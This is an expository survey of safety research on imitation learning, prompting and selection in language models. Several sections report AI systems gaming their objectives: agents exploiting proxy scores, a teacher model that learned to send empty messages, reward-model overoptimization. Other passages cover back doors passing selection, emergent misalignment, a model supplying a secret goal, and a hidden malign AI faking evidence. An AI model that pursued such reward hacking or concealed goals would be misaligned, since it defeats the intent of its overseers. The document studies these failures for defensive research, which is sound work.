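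More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching step T for the first time is itself an unprecedented event, and some enormous values of T, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. An agent can imitate people until such an event, using none of its KL budget, and then start to optimise. Reaching step 10^100 might take longer than the age of the universe, however, so in practice the danger depends on simple new events that occur while the agent is in use.

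### How well this fits trained networks

Solomonoff induction is not computable, so nobody can run it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic as a learning algorithm, but regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If even such reasoning has this weakness, they argue, better predictors may not fix it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also cites recent work suggesting that neural networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction.

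A general preference for simple patterns only partly supports the theorem. The proof requires the imitator to assign some probability to programs that act normally until E and then maximise reward. Gradient descent produces one set of network weights, not a list of every possible program, and there is no proof that the resulting network assigns these programs any probability. It is more plausible that a network trained on log-loss will hedge in unfamiliar situations, and simple behaviour would naturally receive some of the hedged probability. The language-model experiment in the same paper supports that part of the argument, but doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple.

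The size of Δ also matters. If the extra code took 100 bytes, which would be very compact, Δ would be 800 bits and the KL bound 555 nats. A company would need about 2^800 samples to find such behaviour by retrying, which is impossible. Reinforcement learning and repeated filtering don't face this barrier. In principle, 241 rounds of keeping the top tenth would add 555 nats. The KL bound also applies to the total over the agent's remaining lifetime. An agent that takes a million actions, each adding 0.001 nats, reaches 1,000 nats, enough for about 180 bytes of code.

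An agent may be able to work out what earns reward in a situation too unfamiliar for the imitator to work out what a person would do, because goals often carry over to new situations more easily than methods do. For example, it is clear what counts as winning a game of chess from a strange position, even if no one can say which move a particular player would choose. The theorem requires only a reward-seeking policy that the imitator hasn't excluded, so it applies even if the agent understands the new situation no better than the imitator does.

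### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues replace the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one described earlier, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns it and asks a person with the remaining probability. A model counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.

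If the true model of the demonstrator started with weight w, it stays in the leading group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator is then at most its divergence from the pessimistic imitator. For instance, a policy kept within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and it never does anything the demonstrator would never do.

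The same inequality removes ε from the bound on conditioning. Let p′ be the probability that the pessimistic imitator writes a passing program without asking for help. It writes back-doored programs no more often than the programmer does, so they make up at most δ/p′ of its passing programs. If it asks for help so often that p′ is only 0.005, compared with the programmer's pass rate of 0.02, the bound is one in 5,000. The bound for an ordinary imitator with an error of 0.01 was 50%.

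The earlier paper by Cohen and colleagues includes a small simulation of this learner. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million models of the agent. At one point, the leading models' probabilities for one recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 requests, and no client quit.

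The proven limit on asking for help is much weaker. It caps the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking, so requests for help must become rarer. But in the simulation, the cap would be about 10^50 if all the models started with equal weight. Making α smaller makes the guarantee more reliable, but the cap grows with the cube of 1/α. To keep the chance of losing the true model below one in a million, α has to be at least a million times smaller than w, and developers would have to estimate w.

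The main obstacle to applying the guarantee is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might stand in for the leading models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. The guarantee also requires an exact model of a person, which no finite collection of networks is likely to contain.

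### Two related designs

Consensus sampling applies a similar idea to models that already exist. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model assigns to it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it returns nothing.

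The harm rate is at most R times the average rate of the s safest models. Suppose a company has five models, three of which plant back doors once in a million programs. With s = 3 and R = 10, the harm rate is at most one in 100,000, even if an attacker controls the other two models.

The algorithm works only if the models often agree on how likely an output is, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. If each round has a 1% chance of accepting an output, raising the number of rounds from ten to a hundred lowers the chance of returning nothing from 90% to 37%, but allows ten times as much harm. Agreement also gives no protection against errors that all the models share. The theorem about unprecedented situations gives no reason to expect separate Bayesian imitators to hedge differently, since its minimum share for reward-seeking doesn't depend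 on their training data.

Uncertainty after simple new events is a problem for the imitator, but Ebtekar and Cohen use it as a warning signal. Their agent maximises reward, but its initial beliefs allow for a huge penalty, −L, which the real environment never gives. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from novelty and, as far as it can tell, a great deal to lose. When its predicted reward drops below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over.

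They prove that if L is large enough, the optimising part of the agent never triggers a given simple event before a mentor has. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. The agent consults its mentors less and less often, yet eventually performs at least about as well as the best of them. Like the pessimistic imitator, it is not computable. It also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If a superhuman result is a simple event that no mentor could bring about, an L large enough to cover that event stops the agent from achieving it.

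## Arguments: a prompt is evidence, not an outcome

Most people who want better work from a language model ask for it in the prompt instead of sorting through the model's outputs. They might write "by the world's best mathematician" above a blank space. Like the comment about the world's best programmer, this conditions the model on the words, not on the quality of the result, and people also write such words above ordinary work.

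### What the label is worth

Suppose that one text in a million is superb. Half of the superb texts carry the label, and so does one ordinary text in 1,000. A billion texts then include 500 superb ones with the label and about a million ordinary ones with it. By Bayes' rule,

P(superb given the label) = (0.5 × 0.000001)/(0.5 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 1/2,000.

The label makes superb text 500 times as likely, but nearly all labelled text is still ordinary.

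About one text in 1,000 carries the label, so conditioning on it gives a KL divergence from unprompted text of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Conditioning on superb quality itself would make every text superb, with a divergence of 13.8 nats. The label produces half that divergence, but only one labeled text in 2,000 is superb. If we sort the texts into superb and ordinary, as in the earlier proofs, the change in quality accounts for only 0.0026 of the 6.9 nats. The rest comes from the label itself and from whatever else tends to go with it, such as boastfulness.

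A prompt may also be evidence of harm. Suppose one program in 1,000 opens with a comment that the world's best programmer wrote it. By the δ/p bound, prompting with this comment could make back doors up to 1,000 times as common. If people who plant back doors like to advertise their code, so that half of back-doored programs carry the comment, back doors become 500 times as common, the same increase as for superb programs. If those people avoid attention and never write such comments, the prompted programs contain no back doors.

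A more exclusive label would be better evidence, but no wording gets quality cheaply. The labelled superb texts can't outnumber the superb texts, so

P(label) × P(superb given the label) ≤ P(superb).

If half of the labelled texts are superb, the label can appear on at most two texts in a million. Conditioning on the label then takes at least 13.1 nats, almost as much as conditioning on quality.

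Real prompts are far rarer than this. If a model's loss averages 3 nats per word, a particular 20-word request has a probability of about one in 10²⁶. The δ/p bound is then vacuous, even if the request is for a routine that sorts a list. Such a request is presumably safe, but only because its wording has little to do with back doors, so back-doored programs are no more likely than others to follow it. Base rates alone therefore guarantee almost nothing for prompts, and safety depends on who tends to write such words and what they write next.

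### Predicting what a camera would record

Hubinger and colleagues base a safety proposal on this view of prompting. They treat a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show, where the camera is the whole process that collects text from the internet and turns it into training data. To predict the camera's output well, a model needs some representation of the world behind the text.

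They call a prompt an observation conditional because it fixes only what is observed and leaves the model to infer the cause. For example, a security camera may show a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there, or because a thief has put a picture in front of the lens. A user can condition only on the camera image, which is consistent with both explanations.

Hubinger and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution, which is a reasonable prediction, since a paper with that title probably wouldn't contain a full solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, which attributes it to the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction saying the article would present a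 full solution. They point out that this is only a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem, and may not be the model's best attempt at solving it.

They suggest adding more observations, such as detailed technical reviews, news reports and signed testimonials from researchers. In the label example, each independent sign that is 500 times as common on superb texts as on others multiplies the odds that a text is superb by 500. The probability that a text is superb is 0.05% with one sign, 20% with two and 99% with three.

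But the signs may not be independent. They note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would also make a good title for an April Fools' post, and whoever wrote the joke would write the endorsements too. If one text in a million is a thorough hoax that carries every sign, a prompt with three signs produces a superb text only 11% of the time. Adding a fourth sign lowers this to 6%, because every hoax carries it but only half of the superb texts do. They therefore also propose attaching the true date and web address to every training text, so that a user can specify a reliable source. This helps only if false labels never get into the training data.

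A user might ask for research from 2050 in the hope that it will be more advanced, but Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of the time mostly predicted what somebody in the present would write under a future date. One GPT-3.5 model often classified news articles as inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its classifications were erratic, and it could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100.

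### Conditions that favour human authors

Hubinger and colleagues regard careful conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from predictive models. A predictor can output work that nobody has done, as long as somebody plausibly could do it. For example, a user could condition the model on a research team starting a project and ask for the report the team would write a year later. They hope to safely get abilities up to the limit of what any conceivable person or group of people could do. For anything better, the model would almost certainly predict that the author is an AI, and that AI might be malign.

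Even below that limit, an AI may be the more likely author, so they look for conditions that make a human author more probable. The simplest is to ask only about the near future, before anyone is likely to have built a powerful AI. But humans are also less likely to make a great discovery in a short time, which makes a human author less plausible again.

They also consider conditioning on events that would slow AI down, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, a slump in AI research or a severe solar flare. Their most extreme suggestion is a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. The model only has to assign the event a reasonably high probability, and nobody has to want it to happen.

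The next table uses made-up numbers to show why its likelihood matters. The model assigns a one-in-10,000 chance to human researchers solving some problem within a year, and a one-in-1,000 chance to an AI built during that year solving it. It also assigns a one-in-a-million chance that a malign AI already exists in secret and can fake any observation, including the solution. A slowdown makes the newly built AI's success 100 times less likely but doesn't change the human researchers' chance.

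| Author of the solution | No added condition | Slowdown with probability 1 in 2 | Slowdown with probability 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 9% | 89% | 48% |
| AI built during the year | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| AI that already exists in secret | 0.1% | 2% | 48% |

A prompt that reports a slowdown works well if the slowdown is likely. An unlikely slowdown still removes most of the new AIs, but it makes the hidden AI a leading explanation for the report, because that AI could have faked the news too. The user also has to know what probability the model assigns to the event. A model that predicts international politics better than its users might assign a nuclear war a much lower probability than they do.

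Training only on old data would lower the probability of a hidden AI, because powerful AI was less likely in the past, but it would also give the model less data to learn from. A model trained on recent data could instead answer questions about an imaginary past, such as a world with a nuclear war in 2020. However, its training data would show that no such war took place, so the model might treat the prompt as fiction or as a sign of tampering.

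Other suggestions accept some AI involvement. A user could condition on every major laboratory having adopted a safe way to build AI, so that any predicted AI would probably be benign. This requires knowing which methods are safe, and Hubinger and colleagues see it mainly as a backstop. A user could also ask the model how best to condition it, since humans are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment completely.

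They would also split research into many short projects and predict them separately. Feeding one project's results into the next would defeat the purpose, because the model's input would show a year of research appearing overnight, which is much less likely than the same research taking a year.

### Do language models work this way?

*The Case for Predictive Models*, a 2024 follow-up post, describes reactions to the proposal as mostly positive but notes that the ideas largely failed to catch on. Some readers doubted the proposal's premise. One objected that a model probably doesn't infer hidden states of the world from a prompt. The reply was that this description is a way to think about predictors, not a claim about how they work internally.

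Another reader argued that the proposal works only if models generalise almost exactly as conditioned predictors would and users know which condition a prompt imposes. If users try prompts until the results improve, most of the optimisation happens in a way that nobody understands, and the method loses its advantage over reinforcement learning. This is the strongest of the objections, because keeping the prompt that gives the best results is itself outcome selection. The reader also expected that models would need to know they are AIs, and thought they might then imitate a weaker AI. Finally, the reader thought it riskier to wait for larger models that could do the work through conditioning alone than to get the most out of smaller ones. The response was that larger models will arrive anyway and bring the risks of prediction with them.

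These doubts don't affect the label calculation, which requires only that the model's probabilities match its training text, where people do put grand titles on ordinary work. The proposal to predict research after a nuclear war assumes much more, because no training text shows what that research would look like.

### The model's own words

A language model conditions on its own earlier words as well as on the user's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can lead to false conclusions. A person's words and actions are evidence of what that person knows, but the model's own words and actions are not, because the model produced them without that knowledge.

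In the simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and the expert's choices are recorded as data for an imitator. Without the expert's information, the imitator picks each box half of the time, as the expert did. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, because every opened box in its data did, although the true chance is one half.

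Ortega and colleagues correct the error with the do-operator, notation for an action set from outside. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box the imitator opens, ordinary conditioning gives P(θ = a | a) = 1. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves the original belief unchanged, so P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2.

They then simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies its odds that the arm is the best one by six. A loss cuts those odds to a third, so a losing pull still doubles them. In three runs of 20 pulls, this imitator settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. When the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm.

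This problem can break the safety guarantee before any selection takes place. For example, suppose half of the programmer's clean-up jobs involve a test copy of a database and half involve the live one. The programmer knows which is which and wipes only test copies, so the records contain no loss of customer data. If the records leave out which copy each job involved, an imitator that matches them perfectly wipes the database in half of all jobs, regardless of which copy it is. It destroys live data in a quarter of its jobs, and then carries on as if it had wiped a test copy. The do-operator would correct that assumption but wouldn't prevent the wipe. The guarantee that an imitator is as safe as its demonstrator therefore requires the imitator to have the same information as the demonstrator.

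When a model writes word by word and nothing from outside interrupts, the probabilities of successive words multiply to give exactly the right distribution over whole texts. The errors appear when a user, a test or a server responds. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects the assistant, but the guess stays in the conversation as if it were information, and the assistant goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. They expect the effect to be small when the replies make the situation clear.

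Their remedy during training is to let the model act, then have an expert who knows the hidden facts show what they would have done in its place. The model learns to predict the expert's action. An expert must be available throughout training, because recordings don't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistakes. Ortega and colleagues did not solve the problem of learning from recordings alone.

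A model may also recognise its own text as the work of an AI. Hubinger and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write an essay on the future of AI, and at the end it attributed the essay to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the start, it gave the name Sophia. The essay may have been the evidence that changed the prediction, though the model's further training could also have made it more likely to call itself an AI. If a model infers that it is reading its own output, almost anything it writes next is a correct prediction, so predicting correctly no longer requires it to behave like a human.

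### Chat models

After training a chatbot to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checkers prefer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the chatbot remains largely a predictor, but now predicts one character, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Somebody who sabotages code unasked is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because following instructions isn't a sign of malice. In a separate study, researchers found that a feature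 inside GPT-4o that drives such behaviour is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

Marks and colleagues also describe a prompt that was evidence for an unwelcome kind of text. Somebody began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about keeping its secret goal hidden, and the model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, but paperclips are a stock example in discussions of dangerous AI. The model seems to have supplied the secret goal that an AI in such a text would most likely have.

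Hubinger and colleagues wanted to avoid having models predict AIs, but a chat model's character is already an AI. Its behaviour therefore depends partly on how human demonstrators behave and partly on how AIs behave in fiction and news reports. Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which more descriptions of benign AI in the early training data made the assistant behave better, while more descriptions of malign AI made it behave worse.

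Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Chat models make mistakes that no human character would, such as denying that 3 + 5 = 8 and then correcting themselves. They attribute these mistakes to the model playing its character badly, which is plausible but makes the account harder to refute.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025, Hubinger judged that training on prediction alone had kept producing predictors as models grew. Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this stage at 1–5%, down from 5–10% two years earlier, but was more worried about the training that follows. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI badly, so training for good results selects against that character. A stronger model imitates it better, and the same training may then favour it. This repeats the argument about AI authors, with reward in place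 of the prompt. Hubinger worried most that long training on real-world goals would produce an agent with aims of its own. A prompt would then no longer select among predicted authors, and the calculations about labels wouldn't apply.

### Tests of expert personas

When a user tells a chat model "you are a world-class physicist", this is evidence about the kind of answer the user wants, and much weaker evidence about who is writing the answer. Training has also pushed the model towards correct answers even when no one asks for an expert. Both points suggest that such prompts will do little to improve accuracy.

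Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 4* that telling models they were world-class experts didn't reliably make their answers to difficult academic questions more accurate. Experts in the wrong field sometimes did worse, and personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often lowered accuracy. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often still encourages users to assign roles. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told the magazine that people expected personas to help a great deal when language models were new, but that "it matters less today".

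Personas have clearer effects on open-ended work. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that long expert personas raised scores in five of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, with the largest gains in information extraction and in science and technology. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, every version of the expert persona lowered accuracy, and the shortest lowered it least.

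*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 open-ended questions across 38 expert roles. Prompts with a role did best on requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology, where a structured answer that explains the risks is valuable in itself. Prompts without a role did better on conceptual questions in finance, law, science and technology, which called for a short, plain explanation. The paper concludes that personas mainly change the character of an answer and don't broadly make the model more capable.

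These results fit the label calculation but don't confirm it, because a model that already gives its best answer would show the same pattern. A prompt could make such a model imitate less knowledgeable answers, but couldn't add to its knowledge. The tests also measure average performance on existing questions, so they can't show how often a prompt produces something as rare as a one-in-a-million proof.

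A persona can change how a model handles dangerous requests. In the study that used MMLU, a "Safety Monitor" persona made models refuse more attacks on every safety benchmark, including a 17.7% gain on JailbreakBench. Another persona might make them refuse fewer, so a developer who measures a harm rate without a persona can't assume it will hold once users add one.

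## Experiments: what happens as selection gets harder

The bounds so far describe the most damage that selection could do. The actual damage depends on where the score is wrong, which researchers have to find out by experiment. Most of their experiments select by a proxy score and track a measure of true quality that is not used in the selection.

### Copying only the best-scoring players

Carey tested quantilizers on three games whose scores left out part of the intended goal. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish line as quickly as possible, but the score at each moment was how far right the car was. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the score was how far it leaned forward. Video Pinball used its ordinary score, which players can increase indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table.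 Carey counted time spent doing this as a loss.

The data were recordings of people playing Mountain Car 901 times, Hopper 3,835 times and Video Pinball 380 times. For each game, Carey trained one network to copy all the recordings, others to copy only the top-scoring fraction, and a reinforcement learner to maximise the score.

The reinforcement learners exploited the score every time. One stayed on the right-hand hill, one leaned forward until it fell over, and one trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learners in all three games, but only the Hopper quantilizer that copied the top hundredth clearly beat plain imitation. Larger fractions made little difference in Hopper, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's abstract overstates these results when it reports that quantilization "outperforms baselines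 on these tasks".

Video Pinball was the only game where Carey's theorem gave a guarantee, because the trick could only lower the true reward. But the theorem describes an exact quantilizer, and taking the top 1% of 380 games leaves only about four to imitate. Copying higher-scoring players didn't even clearly raise the game score. Hopper had ten times as much data, and its players tended to do better when they leaned further forward, so ranking them by lean selected skilled players.

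The Hopper networks also exceeded the cap on density ratios. A human player could push each joint fully one way, fully the other way or not at all, but the networks applied the average of the pushes they predicted. They could therefore use forces that no player had used, which in theory leaves a quantilizer without a guarantee. The quantilizer did well anyway, so the experiment supports copying good players more than it supports the theorem.

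### When a score stops tracking quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements of quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They treated this 6-billion-parameter model's scores as the truth, used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of the labels. They then used the smaller models to select answers from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so the experiment started with something close to an imitator.

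As selection got harder, the true score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score closely followed

d × (α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d × (α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

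The formulas also give a rough idea of how quickly the gains disappear. For best-of-n, the curve returns to its starting height at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If true quality peaked at n = 100, the whole gain would be gone at about 5 million samples, well beyond the tested range. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak, although the peak was higher. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence can't be used to compare the amount of selection across methods. This agrees with the earlier proofs, in which methods with the same divergence had very different density ratios.

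If the proxy were true quality plus an independent error, with both normally distributed, true quality would always rise with the proxy. If the two had equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy would be real. The proof that selection can raise true quality without limit also assumed independent errors with light tails. The measured decline in true quality means that real errors didn't meet these conditions. Gao and colleagues suspect that reward models fail on answers unlike those they learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

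A better imitator did not delay the problem. When a 6-billion-parameter model replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, the true score improved less but peaked at almost the same divergence. Larger reward models did help. The experiment's main weakness is that the "true" score came from another reward model with the same architecture, which may make the same errors as the proxies.

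*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended these curves to methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's comparisons of answers standing in for true quality. Its error is half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

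Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192, grew roughly in line with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies this square root by only 1.4. For the smallest proxy, ln M itself fits about equally well, so the exact formula remains uncertain, but under either one each further gain takes many times more data.

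Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on useful selection. In their model, where answer quality is normally distributed, selection based on M comparisons can benefit from at most ln(1 + 2M) nats of KL divergence. For 300,000 comparisons, this is 13.3 nats. Selection within this limit can still be unsafe. Conditioning that uses 13.3 nats makes the outputs it keeps 600,000 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million harm could reach 60% of the output before extra selection stopped being useful.

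### When the right answer is known

Mathematics problems don't need a second reward model, because a program can check the answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* reports tests on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, with 20,000 answers drawn for each problem and one of four reward models used to select among them. With the smallest reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, for several language models. The table gives the final change in accuracy for one of these language models, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 samples and margins of error of about one percentage point.

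| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was right less often than a single random answer. With the strongest, the same amount of selection clearly improved accuracy. The cap on the density ratio is 8,192 in every row, so the worst case for a rare harm is the same whether selection helps or hurts accuracy. A company therefore can't infer from rising accuracy that its selection is safe.

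InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises chi-squared divergence, avoided the decline, but the comparison favours it. The researchers picked the best caution parameter β for each case but left best-of-n at 8,192 samples, although a smaller n would have avoided much of the decline. Many of the differences are also within the margin of error. The researchers attribute this to the answers being either right or wrong, which makes this one of the cases where best-of-n already does nearly as well as any method can.

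The damage also depends on the task. On harder competition problems, using the weakest reward model to pick the best of 8,192 outputs raised accuracy by 3.3%, but the margin of error was larger than the gain.

### Choosing less greedily

Soft best-of-n is another way to avoid the decline. It picks one of the n samples at random, favouring high scores by making each sample's probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero this is plain imitation, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

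In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) first tested a proxy score that they had broken on purpose. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy score exactly right except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower true quality. As n grew, the true reward from best-of-n rose at first and then fell. When the fault affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards. At n = 50, best-of-n selects a response from the faulty 5% in 92% of batches.

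They then trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true score under best-of-n rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak and stayed there. Some proxies conflicted with the true score from the start, and for these the best λ was zero, which means no selection.

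A smaller λ also reduces the possible increase in harm. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, soft best-of-100 with λ = 10 makes the highest-scoring programs about ten times as likely, compared with 100 times for ordinary best-of-100. But a developer needs a sample of responses with true scores to choose λ. Collecting one is practical for ordinary quality, but a harm that never appears in the sample can't influence the choice.

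Khalaf and colleagues describe the rise and fall as inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement. Under the theorem, average true reward either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of true reward, and it is false at that level of generality. Suppose that programs in the bottom half of the scorer's ranking don't work, those from the median to the 99th percentile do, those from there to the 99.99th percentile don't work despite their high scores, and those above that do. The share of working programs is then 49% for a single sample, 90% for best-of-10, 10% for best-of-1,000 and almost 100% for best-of-100,000. The theorem does hold if average true quality changes direction at most once from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

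A safety test can mislead even if the rate of back doors changes direction only once as selection gets harder. Suppose ten programs in a million have back doors, nine of them spread through the bottom half of the ranking and one at the very top. Best-of-4 cuts the rate to about five in a million, because it rarely picks a program from the bottom half. Best-of-100 raises it to about 100 in a million. A company that tested only small batches would conclude that selection made its software safer.

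### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The language-model experiment by Cohen and colleagues tests whether a limit on KL divergence keeps a model's behaviour humanlike. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, played a student in a written conversation. A second model, which also started as Mixtral, played the teacher and was rewarded when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive.

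Cohen and colleagues had trouble with the usual KL penalty, because once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. They built a network that could not exceed a fixed total KL divergence per conversation, and tried limits of 10 and 20 nats.

The trained teachers mostly sent empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Conversations had a fixed length, so shorter exchanges left room for more of them. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies.

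Almost all the divergence came in the first few messages. Once a transcript contains several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts more silence, so staying silent adds hardly any KL divergence. In longer conversations with the same total limit, empty messages were as frequent as before under the 10-nat limit and more frequent under the 20-nat limit. Spreading the limit over more words didn't make the teacher behave more like a human, so a low divergence per word offers little reassurance that it will.

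GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

This result is relevant to the theorem that an ideal Bayesian imitator can't rule out simple behaviour its demonstrators would never show. Conditioning on an event with a probability of one in 22,000 produces a distribution with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the original. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student's worries with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was within 10 nats of the imitator but further than that from people. They didn't measure how often human teachers do this, so the claim about people rests on their judgement, which seems sound.

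Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure the theorem predicts. They also did only a few runs and discarded one of the four 10-nat teachers because it had not learned to earn much reward. Still, the teacher shows how a model can find a rare but simple pattern in an imitator and then follow it with almost no further KL divergence.

### Asking for the good label

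Selection can also lower the rate of harm if the criterion detects the harm. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small language models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of internet text or code. In one version, a classifier scored every sentence, and they put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it depending on whether the score passed a threshold. They then generated text by prompting the model with the "good" label.

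This is return-conditioning applied to language. For offensive language, the average toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011, a factor of about 13. Under the formula for harm after conditioning, δ × s/p, this means that harmful text met the criterion about 8% as often as text in general. Scores for the most toxic outputs fell by about as much.

The proofs showed that screening out a rare harm requires little KL divergence, so the model should keep most of its abilities. It largely kept them on language tasks, and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, but it was worse at writing code.

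Korbak and colleagues also tried the simpler method of discarding low-scoring documents before training. This is similar to fine-tuning on filtered outputs, except that the filter acts on human text. Filtering also made the output less harmful, but in two of the three tasks it damaged the model's general abilities more than any other method they tried. The labelled model could still learn from the bad text without having to imitate it.

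The timing of the labels also mattered. In a test on leaking personal information, where lower scores are better, a model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, while one trained with them only in the second half scored 0.0018. With perfect learning, both would reach the same conditional distribution, so the gap suggests that fine-tuning approximates conditioning imperfectly, even with more than a billion tokens of labelled data.

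The label's protection weakened under attack, and well-chosen prompts could outweigh it. Another language model searched for prompts that would draw out bad text, building over ten rounds on whichever had worked best. The labelled model's text kept getting worse, with no clear sign of levelling off, though on toxicity and personal information it still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary model.

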